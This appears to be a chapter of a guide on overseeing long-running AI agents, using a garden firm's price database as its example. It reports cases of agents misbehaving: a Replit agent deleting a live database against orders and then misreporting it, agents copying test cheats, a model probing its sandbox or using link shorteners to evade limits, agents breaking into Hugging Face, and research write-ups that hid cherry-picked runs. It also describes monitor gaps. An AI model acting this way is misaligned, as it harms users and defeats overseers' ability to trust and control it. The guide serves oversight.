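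Software can also stop some requests before they reach a person. Hossain and colleagues used their tracker as a gate that blocked every action with the verdict "violation" or "unknown", without asking anyone. In 120 runs with planted attacks, the gate reduced the number of runs with a harmful action from 52 to 6 for one small model and from 58 to 7 for another. It also prevented each agent from completing four of 120 harmless tasks. When the tracker's records were incomplete, though, blocking every "unknown" action reduced the completion rate for harmless tasks to 76.7%.

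Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person instead and telling them what evidence is missing. The garden firm's owner might then learn that the harness has no record of how a subagent produced products.csv. The owner can open the file and look for the cost column in a minute, without knowing about the previous 200 steps.

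## Spacing checkpoints as tasks get longer

The owner sees an approval prompt whenever the agent makes a request, but somebody has to decide when to hold a milestone review. Checking every hour uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, but an owner who waits until the fifth day may find that the agent built the whole database on a mistake it made on the first day.

How often to check an agent's work depends on how often the agent makes errors, how much harm an error does while it goes uncorrected, and how likely the reviewer is to notice it. Research on task horizons gives a first, rough idea of how often agents make errors.

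### Tasks that take a person a week

An agent's task horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, describes how it measures this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals to do software tasks and records their times. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

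METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), drawing on press coverage of METR's measurements, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would be about ten times longer in a year.

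The trend is more certain than any single figure. In METR's previous set of 228 tasks, only five took people 16 hours or more. The new set has longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates. Some models also cheat, and their horizons depend on how METR counts those runs. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in June 2026 the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates METR's results under different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

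Even with an exact horizon, the owner wouldn't know how long to leave an agent alone. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and the agent is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. The person is also someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and the task has to be a coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Looking up 2,000 products at twelve shops might take a person 400 hours at a minute per lookup, but METR would count most of that as a one-minute task done many times. Matching the products across shops may be the only long task in the project.

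Horizons also look much shorter outside benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times the one for real work at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google, which was about nine minutes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. METR's tasks have clear success criteria that software can check, but much office work doesn't. The garden firm's database is in between, because anyone can check a price but matching two similar hedge trimmers takes judgment.

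In a survey that Pan and colleagues published in December 2025, 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. That survey predates the current models, and some agents now run far longer. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) mentions a 25-hour Codex run and Claude Code projects that lasted several days. These are demonstrations of what is possible, so the typical deployed agent may still stop much sooner.

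### Early errors that surface late

To space reviews well, an owner also needs to know when errors occur during a run. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, most of them attempts to answer research questions. They had Claude read each trace in full and find the earliest error that led to the failure.

In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections, the median error occurred 18% of the way through. The failure usually became visible after another 67% of the run. In a five-day run, an error in the 22nd hour would become visible about 80 hours later. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the errors were wrong decisions by an agent that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as a fact the agent never looked up or a check it never performed.

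In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent assigned to verify some gyms noted that their distances were "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified.

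Suppose the price agent decides late on the first day that two products match whenever the first six characters of their part numbers agree. The rule treats a hedge trimmer sold with a battery and the same model sold without one as the same product, although one shop's page lists them separately. An owner who opens the database that evening will see plausible prices. To find the error, the owner has to ask how the agent matches products and what evidence it based the rule on. In an early review, the owner should therefore spend less time on the output and more on the agent's assumptions and their sources.

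A second model can help by searching the trace for contradictions before the owner reviews it. In Claude's assessment, an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the failures, while human review could have caught only 33%. Wang and colleagues didn't rerun the agents with these controls, so the percentages are judgments about old traces, not measured detection rates.

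An error still has to be repaired after it is found. In 34 runs the agents responded to a problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the same false belief. Returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it. A restored agent may also repeat actions that already took effect, including payments. In the hedge trimmer case, the owner has to correct the matching rule and have the agent recheck every row that depends on it.

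These results come from older systems and short runs. Half of the runs in the study's largest group had nine steps or fewer, and 18% of the way through a nine-step run is only the second step. An agent that works for five days may go wrong at quite different points. Also, nobody has checked Claude's annotations against a full set of human ones. People had already marked the decisive mistake in the same 88 runs, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of them. Claude chose an earlier step than they did in 37 runs and a later one in 11. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which first errors came early and symptoms late, so the general pattern probably isn't limited to their sample.

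### Calculating a review interval

The owner can use a simple model of these considerations to choose T, the number of hours between reviews. Let C be the cost of one review, λ the number of errors the agent makes per hour, L the loss for each hour an error remains uncorrected, and d the detection rate, or the chance that a review catches an existing error. The owner wants the T with the lowest total cost.

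The reviews themselves cost C/T per hour. An error arises, on average, halfway between two reviews, so it stands for T/2 hours before anyone could catch it. Each review that misses it adds another T hours. It takes 1/d reviews on average to catch an error, and all but the last of them miss it, so the average error stands for

T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2) hours.

Multiplying this by λ and L gives the hourly loss from errors, and the total cost per hour is

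C/T + λLT(1/d − 1/2).

Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. The sum is lowest where the two are equal, at

T* = √(C / (λL(1/d − 1/2))).

Suppose a review takes an hour of the owner's time, worth $40. The agent makes one serious error every 50 hours, so λ is 0.02, and each uncorrected error costs $50 an hour in wasted machine time, tokens and later repairs. If the owner catches every error at the next review, the best interval is 8.9 hours. If each review catches only half of the errors present, the best interval falls to 5.2 hours. Over five days of continuous running, the owner would do about 13 reviews in the first case and 23 in the second.

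The owner can only guess at most of these inputs, but the best interval isn't very sensitive to them. Because of the square root, quadrupling the error rate only halves the interval. Doubling or halving the best interval raises the total cost by 25%. Two reviews a day, at breakfast and after closing time, would cost the perfect reviewer 4% more than the ideal schedule, and the reviewer who misses half of the errors 38% more.

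Reviews and standing errors together cost about $1,070 over the five days with the perfect reviewer and $1,860 with the other. The agent's $3,000 budget includes none of this, so the database costs considerably more than the owner planned to spend.

The formula assumes that errors are equally likely at any time. If half of them arise in the first 18% of the run, as in Wang and colleagues' sample, the owner should review the work more often early on. With the same total number of errors and a perfect reviewer, the best interval between reviews becomes 5.4 hours for roughly the first day and 11.5 hours after that. The total number of reviews hardly changes.

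A task horizon can provide a starting value for the error rate. If an agent makes task-ruining errors at a constant rate and has a 50% horizon of H hours, it makes about 0.69/H of them per hour of human work. For a 40-hour horizon, that is 0.017. The agent works faster than a person, so it makes more errors per hour of running time. At five times human speed, λ would be 0.087 per hour of running time, and the perfect reviewer's interval would shrink from 8.9 hours to 4.3. This is a crude estimate, because success depends heavily on the particular task. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon and always failed at another third.

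The same reasoning suggests that if an agent's horizon becomes four times longer, its error rate per hour drops to a quarter and the best interval between reviews doubles. If people then give the agent tasks four times as long, each task needs twice as many reviews as before. Reviewers will also take longer when they have more work to read at each review, which raises C and favours fewer, larger reviews.

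### Three cases the formula gets wrong

Some harm happens all at once. If the agent emails the firm's purchase costs to a publisher, a review ten minutes later does no more good than one the next day. The formula treats every loss as building up by the hour, so it isn't useful for such actions. They need a hard limit or prior approval, however often the owner reviews the work.

The formula also assumes that a reviewer who misses an error has a fresh chance of catching it next time. That is reasonable if the owner was in a hurry or looked at the wrong rows, but an owner who doesn't know that the hedge trimmer comes in two versions will miss the same error at every review.

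This difference can reverse the advice. Suppose the owner catches half of all errors at the first opportunity and can never recognise the other half. Each review still catches half of the new errors, but extra reviews help only with errors the owner can recognise, so the best interval rises from 5.2 hours to 12.6. In the example, the agent makes an average of 2.4 errors in five days, and 1.2 of them would stay in the database however often the owner looked. A different kind of check would help more than another review by the owner. An employee who sells the tools could look at the matches, or the owner could compare the agent's prices with a few recent receipts.

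Errors can also compound, which calls for shorter intervals between checkpoints. In 74 of the 95 runs, agents kept a false belief or faulty result and used it again. One study that Wang and colleagues cite found that an agent's code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks probably explain part of that gap, since they produce more failures both before and after. But in another experiment, a model's accuracy fell after researchers deliberately put wrong results into its history, so earlier errors do seem to cause later ones.

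If the hourly loss from a standing error starts at $50 and grows by $50 every hour, the perfect reviewer should check every 4.5 hours instead of every 8.9. Wang and colleagues make a similar point with a hypothetical agent that has a 3% chance of making an error at each step. While an error stands, each step has a 5% chance of turning it into an irreversible failure. If errors are never repaired, the agent has about a 10% chance of getting through 100 steps without such a failure. If each step also has a 25% chance of repairing a standing error, the chance rises to about 60%.

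### How many reviews it takes to reach 95%

An owner may care more about reaching a target success rate than about finding the cheapest schedule. Suppose an agent working alone completes a task correctly half the time, and the owner wants 95%. The reviews have to catch nine out of ten failures early enough to repair them. If each review has an independent 50% chance of catching a given error, three chances to catch it leave an eighth of the errors, for a success rate of about 94%. Four chances raise the success rate to about 97%. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on its own needs only two to reach 95%.

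These counts are optimistic because they hold only if every repair works and every error arises early enough to go through all the reviews. An error made on the last afternoon may go through only the final check.

Blind spots limit what any number of reviews can achieve. If the reviewer can't recognise a fifth of the failures, an agent that succeeds half the time without review will never exceed 90% with it. Wang and colleagues estimate that people could reach only 33% of failures, in which case even flawless reviewing would raise the success rate from 50% to about 66%. That estimate rests on Claude's judgment of old runs, so it is better treated as a warning than as a forecast. An owner who needs 95% from such an agent would be wise to combine human reviews with automatic checks, or to choose a smaller task.

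### Clocks, milestones, spending and doubts

A review doesn't have to happen at a fixed time. The agent's progress, its spending or its own uncertainty can also trigger one.

| Trigger | Example | Main advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Every morning and evening | Works even if the agent is stuck or wrong about its progress | Often falls in the middle of a job, when there is little to judge |
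| Milestone | After the trial on two shops | The owner sees a finished piece that is easier to check | A stuck agent never reaches it, and the agent may declare it too early |
| Spending threshold | After every $400 | Comes sooner when the agent spends faster | Cheap errors and idle waiting don't set it off |
| Uncertainty | Two sources disagree about a product | Directs the owner to a particular problem | A confident mistake doesn't set it off |

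Milestones are most useful just before the agent multiplies its work. An error in the trial affects two shops, but once the three subagents have applied the same method to the other ten, the owner has to pay to redo them all. Hossain and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues' 2026 model of when an agent should ask its user to confirm progress. In its simplest form, this decision means weighing the effort of a review against the rework it might prevent.

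Let p be the chance that an error is present and R the cost of the work that would depend on it. A review that costs C is worthwhile if

p × d × R > C.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the trial went wrong in a way that would spoil the rest, and a 50% chance that the owner would notice this in a review. The other ten shops will cost $1,700, so the review saves $170 on average and costs $40. With these values, a review pays for itself whenever more than $400 of further work depends on the result. $400 is also a sensible spending threshold. At the budget's average rate of $25 an hour, it lasts 16 hours, but an agent that suddenly rents more machines will reach it much sooner. The threshold won't catch an agent that is just waiting for a reply, like the one in the simulated software company.

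Uncertainty triggers would call the owner only when something seems wrong, but they depend on the agent or another program noticing the problem, and agents recognise failure late, as their cost estimates showed. In Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs, a problem was flagged in 29, and an agent expressed doubt in another 14. A trigger that reacted to all of these signals would still have missed more than half of the failures. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers made agents' tools return faulty results. The agents flagged 91% of the explicit error messages but only 59% of the wrong values that looked plausible, which are the kind of mistake a price database is most likely to contain.

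Still, passing on a doubt that an agent has already expressed takes almost no effort. The harness could search the traces for phrases such as "simulated", "assuming" and "could not verify" and collect the matches for the next review, interrupting the owner only if a doubt affects many products. A list like this would have shown someone the note about the gyms.

The garden firm can combine all four triggers without many interruptions. The agent stops after the trial on two shops, and again after matching the first 100 products, before it applies the matching rule to the other 1,900. The owner also checks every morning and evening, and around midday on the first day. If spending since the last review reaches $400, the harness starts no new jobs until the owner has checked. That makes about a dozen reviews in five days. The routine ones should be short, because the owner's attention will tend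 to fade when most reviews find nothing. The owner can reserve the full hour for the two stops before the agent repeats its method on a much larger scale.

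## Watching a run and stopping it in time

Between reviews, the garden firm's agent works for hours without asking for permission. If something goes wrong in that time, someone has to notice and interrupt it. Many users of coding agents already work this way, letting the agent act without approval and stepping in when they see a problem.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) traced how users' oversight changed with experience in Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

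Anthropic attributes this to experienced users supervising differently. They let the agent run and watch for trouble, whereas someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Harder tasks probably have longer turns too, which give the user more time to interrupt. The rate of interruptions per turn could therefore rise even if people paid no closer attention.

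The data also don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. A user who stops the agent just before it deletes a folder counts the same as one who stops it a minute later, and a user who never notices the deletion isn't counted. To judge timing, researchers would have to mark the point in each session where a careful person would have stepped in, including sessions with no interruptions.

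Many interruptions had practical reasons that had little to do with danger. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, people already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

The garden firm's run also differs from most of these sessions because the price agent will work for five days, mostly with nobody watching. The median turn in the sessions lasted about 45 seconds, so the user was often still at the keyboard. The longest turn in a thousand lasted around 45 minutes.

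### When the agent stops to ask

The agent can also interrupt itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its questions may expose an ambiguous request before the owner sees any result.

However, most of these pauses were about how to do the work. In 35% the agent offered a choice between approaches, and in 21% it asked for test results or other diagnostic information. Only 11% were requests for approval or confirmation before an action. Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

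In another 12% of the pauses, the agent asked for missing passwords or other access. The garden firm's owner should treat such a question as a request to change the rules. The rules forbid logging in to any shop, so if the agent reports that it needs a login for the twelfth shop, sending one would mean changing that rule, even though it seems like the helpful reply.

If nobody answers a question about one shop, the agent can carry on with the others. If the question affects every row, such as whether prices should include delivery, waiting wastes less than carrying on.

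### Noticing, deciding and halting

When the agent doesn't stop itself, someone has to notice the problem, decide to intervene, and halt the run. The damage depends on how long these steps take in total and how fast the agent works.

Suppose the price agent and its three subagents together make 20 tool calls a minute. The invented times below illustrate how much depends on whether anyone is available.

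| Situation | Noticing | Deciding | Halting | Tool calls in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner is watching the screen | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute | 60 |
| Alert arrives while the owner serves customers | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 420 |
| Alert arrives at 11 p.m., owner reads it at 7 a.m. | 8 hours | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 9,720 |
| Harness detects the problem and pauses the run | 1 minute | None | 1 minute | 40 |

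A faster stop button would hardly help overnight, because nearly all of the delay comes before anyone presses it. The operator of an agent on DN42 took a day to notice its spending. Summer Yue noticed within minutes that OpenClaw was deleting her email and decided at once to stop it, but she had trouble because her stop commands were only messages to the agent.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which the company's research infrastructure runs a model. Once someone decides to intervene, the system stops the job's model output within 35 seconds. Model output also stops if Control Room itself fails, so a broken stop system can't leave the models running unsupervised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes fast stopping as one of several safeguards, including sandboxes and monitoring.

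The 35 seconds it takes to halt a run begin only after the decision to halt it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the company's targets, as of August, for the steps before that. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the response would take about an hour, and halting would account for about 1% of it.

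A false tip to the Philadelphia police shows how long noticing and reporting can take. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, Claude filled in a form on the police's website for unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. The police learned of the tip on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

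The 81 days between the tip and the notification include the time Anthropic took both to find the incident and to report it, so they aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's 35 seconds. Even a 35-second stop wouldn't have prevented the tip, because submitting a form takes only a moment. Actions this quick have to be blocked in advance, as the deletion of PocketOS's database showed.

### How an alert reaches a person

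Nobody can read 20 tool calls a minute for five days, so a monitor has to filter what a person sees. A single check produces too many alerts. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the garden firm's agents would set off about five false alarms an hour.

Large developers therefore screen agents' activity in stages. In OpenAI's system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If a breach of a critical security boundary seems likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

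A monitor can also intervene before alerting a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for test environments that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

The garden firm needs something much simpler, with a response that suits each signal:

| Signal | What the harness does | When the owner hears of it |
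|---|---|---|
| A subagent tries to submit a login form | Blocks the request and pauses that subagent | Immediately |
| Spending runs at three times the planned rate | Starts no new jobs | Immediately |
| A shop's server becomes slow or returns errors | Stops all requests to that shop | At the next review |
| A third of one shop's prices change overnight | Marks the rows as doubtful | At the next review |

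Pausing only a single subagent or shop reduces the working time lost to a false alarm. If the harness paused everything at 11 p.m. and the owner found in the morning that nothing was wrong, the firm would have lost eight of its 120 hours.

### What monitors miss

The simplest failure is not monitoring the run at all. Until its August changes, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the workloads it considered most dangerous and did not cover every training run or test that used tools. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents worked together for months before breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They left notes for one another on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know existed.

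Anthropic's search for security incidents in old test runs had a similar gap. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents. The search left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had access. Anthropic came across these in August, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

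Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed only those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but the search would have missed any incident that left none of the expected signs.

A monitor can also check every action and still miss the pattern they form. OpenAI describes a long-running model that spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox so that it could publish its work on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. An hour of failed commands shows that the agent is trying to get past a restriction, but any one of them can look like ordinary troubleshooting. OpenAI concludes that monitoring individual actions is no longer enough for models that work for hours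 or days.

A monitor with a list of forbidden sites can still miss some workarounds. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude used link shorteners to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. The garden firm's gateway should therefore check the final address a link leads to.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

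Reviewing one agent at a time can miss a problem that spreads through the team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty visible test that every correct program failed, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to a test and told them to report a task they couldn't complete.

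Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. When the record included a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Catching cheats gave limited protection in one experiment. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it there cheated. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label acts as permission, and that rejected code lacks this permission but still shows other agents a method that works.

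Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without any labels. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

Suppose the garden firm's harness accepts a row if it has a price, a source page and today's date. One subagent can't reach a shop, so it copies yesterday's prices and changes the date. The rows pass. The subagent then describes the method in a notes file that all three subagents share, and the other two start using it. An owner who reads only the third subagent's trace will see an agent that follows the team's notes and passes every check. To find where the method began, the owner has to compare the traces and see which subagent wrote the note and which ones read it. Finding one subagent that redates old prices is therefore reason enough to check all three.

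An early warning helps reduce cheating. When a record without labels contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. In another experiment, the record already labelled the cheat "accepted", and 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%.

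Replacing the agents may work better than correcting them. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that started with an empty record. The garden firm could delete the shortcut from the notes and start new subagents, though Vaid has not tested whether removing a cheat from the record stops the spread. Vaid also recommends running hidden tests before a system accepts any work. For the price database, the harness could compare a few rows with the live pages.

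We can't infer from these experiments how often this happens in ordinary projects, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem that no honest solution could pass. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model's good record in one setting may not carry over to another.

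### A procedure for stopping the run

Stopping the main agent may leave its subagents working, and a script on a rented machine needs no agent at all once it has started. The owner therefore needs a written procedure that covers more than the model:

1. **Freeze spending.** Set the remaining balance in the harness to zero and block new machines in the cloud account, so that nothing new starts while the owner deals with the rest.
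2. **Revoke credentials.** Disable the agent's cloud key, its database account and its access through the gateway. Some services let an open session continue after a password or key changes, so end those sessions too.
3. **Stop the subagents and the rented machines.** End each subagent's loop in the harness, then shut down every machine from the cloud provider's own control panel. Don't delete the machines yet, because their disks may hold the only copy of some logs.
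4. **List the commitments already made.** Look for messages, forms, orders, subscriptions, scheduled jobs and files shared with outsiders. Use the gateway's log and the providers' records as well as the agent's account.
5. **Preserve the trace.** Copy the traces of all four agents, the gateway's log and the cloud provider's event log to a place the agent can't change.

The owner should carry out these steps from a separate administrator account, since revoking the agent's credentials could otherwise lock the owner out too. It is also better not to ask the agent to clean up after itself, because it would need its access back and could delete the evidence.

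Stopping a run safely takes some preparation before it starts. If the harness keeps a subagent's trace only in memory, stopping the subagent may erase the trace, so the harness should save each step as it happens. The database should also undo any half-finished change automatically, because a sudden stop could otherwise leave some rows with new prices and old dates.

The firm can also copy how Control Room handles its own failure. Each rented machine could contact the harness every ten minutes and shut itself down if it gets no response. The machines would then stop even if the owner's computer crashed, but a brief internet fault at night would also interrupt the run.

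The owner can rehearse a shutdown in a few minutes. They can start one subagent and one machine on a harmless task, time the shutdown steps, and then check the cloud provider's list for anything still running.

### What stopping the model leaves in place

Stopping the model prevents its next action but doesn't reverse the earlier ones. An email it sent stays in the recipient's inbox, an order it placed may still bind the firm, and a program it started on someone else's computer keeps running.

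SecurityWeek reported that in one incident Anthropic investigated, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen third parties installed it, and the model used it to enter a real security company's systems. Switching off the model at that point would not have removed the package from anyone's computer. The people affected had to be able to find out about it and remove it themselves.

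The list of commitments shows the owner what still needs attention. Items that get worse with time, such as an order the firm can cancel free of charge until the evening, should come first. Others need a message to someone outside the firm, so the list should record who received what and when.

If a subagent had logged in to the competitor's trade portal, for example, stopping it would leave the wholesale prices in the firm's database. The owner would have to delete them from there and from the nightly backups, which the agent has no permission to touch, and then tell the competitor what happened.

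## Checking the finished work and the agent's report

Most runs end without an emergency. On the fifth day, the garden firm's agent reports that the database is finished and covers all 2,000 products, that 49 of 50 test prices match the shops' live pages, and that it spent $2,610. It also reports that the firm has the lowest price on 60% of its products, and concludes that the owner has little reason to cut prices.

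Before accepting the work or acting on it, the owner should check six things:

1. Test the result against the original request and its conditions, because the agent's report may describe a smaller task.
2. Check each important claim against a record the agent couldn't edit, such as a shop's live page or the web gateway's log.
3. Compare the reported spending with the providers' bills.
4. List the choices the agent made without asking, and decide which of them matter.
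5. Read part of the trace, starting with steps that deleted, filtered or tested something.
6. Look for anything the run left behind, such as machines, scheduled jobs or open accounts.

For the first check, it helps to turn the request into a list of requirements and go through them one by one. Epoch AI uses a rubric this way to grade agents' work on its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Work that misses a third of its requirements can still look finished to someone who skims it.

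### Two misleading reports

An agent's report is useful for deciding what to check, but it is weak evidence that the work is right. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had repeatedly told it to change nothing, including eleven times in capital letters.

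The agent then gave two false accounts. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes it telling Lemkin that the database "appears empty" and that something must have cleared the data since his last login. It later admitted that it had run the command itself. It also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. But Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, and The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

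The agent may not have known about that feature, since SaaStr notes that it had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. But Lemkin could have lost the data whether the agent was lying or mistaken. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. The agent's confession needs checking too, because its explanation that it "panicked" is more text from the same model. A log of the command would be evidence of what the agent did. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent reportedly also produced fake data and fabricated test results.

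Newer agents can mislead without saying anything plainly false. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a new technique for training language models. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch adjusted for its slower training, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

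Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the new methods in detail, although those methods did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups weren't directly untrue but left out so much that the researchers had to check every result. GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch tested later, based its method on the human paper's technique without mentioning it.

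This was a single research task, so it doesn't show how often agents write such reports. But the same trick would work on the garden firm's acceptance test, which requires at least 48 of 50 prices to match. If only 90% of the prices in the database are correct, a random sample of 50 has about an 11% chance of passing. If the agent draws ten samples and reports the best one, the chance rises to about 69%, and "49 of 50 match" would still be true of the sample it reports. The owner can prevent this by choosing the 50 prices personally.

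METR (2026) believes that the exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats on its tests. An owner who asks the agent to "make sure the test passes" may get work that passes the test but doesn't do what the owner wanted.

### The deleted sale prices

Even a fairly drawn sample of 50 can fail to show the most serious fault in this database, which is that valid records are missing. During a promotion, some shops show only the sale price. The database also has a column for the regular price, so the agent treated these records as incomplete and deleted them. It had collected 18,000 prices, since not every shop stocks every product, and it kept 16,200.

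The 1,800 deleted records were the competitors' special offers, but the remaining records show no sign that anything is missing. All 2,000 products still have prices from other shops, the automatic count of incomplete records is zero, and the prices match the live pages. The firm therefore appears to have the lowest price on 1,200 products, or 60%. The special offers undercut it on 250 of those, so the correct figure is 950, or 47.5%, and the owner may want to cut prices after all.

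The agent chose to delete incomplete records, which changed the answer, and nothing in its report would lead the owner to ask about the deletion. Deleting such records is often sensible, and doing so didn't break any of the owner's rules.

A sample can reveal the deletion only if it is drawn from the shops' pages rather than the database. If the owner picks 50 rows from the database and looks them up at the shops, the sample can't include a deleted record. If the owner instead picks 50 products at random from the shops' pages and looks for them in the database, an average of about five will be missing, and the chance that none is missing is only about 0.5%. The owner needs both checks, the first to find wrong prices and the second to find missing records.

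Here is what all six checks might turn up:

| Check | What the owner does | What turns up |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | Looks for 50 products from the shops' pages in the database | Five are missing |
| Claims | Compares the number of product pages in the gateway's log with the number of prices | 18,000 pages but 16,200 prices |
| Spending | Adds up the bills for machines and tokens | $2,690 instead of $2,610, because one machine has stood idle for 80 hours |
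| Unasked choices | Asks the agent for a list and compares it with the scripts that cleaned the data | The deletion, and a members' price recorded as the regular price at one shop |
| Trace | Searches for commands that delete or filter records | The step that removed 1,800 records |
| Side effects | Looks through the cloud account | The idle machine, and a nightly job that still visits all twelve shops |

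At $1 an hour, the idle machine would cost another $720 over the next 30 days if nobody shut it down. Bills can arrive late, so the owner should check them again a few days after the run and revoke the agent's credentials in the meantime.

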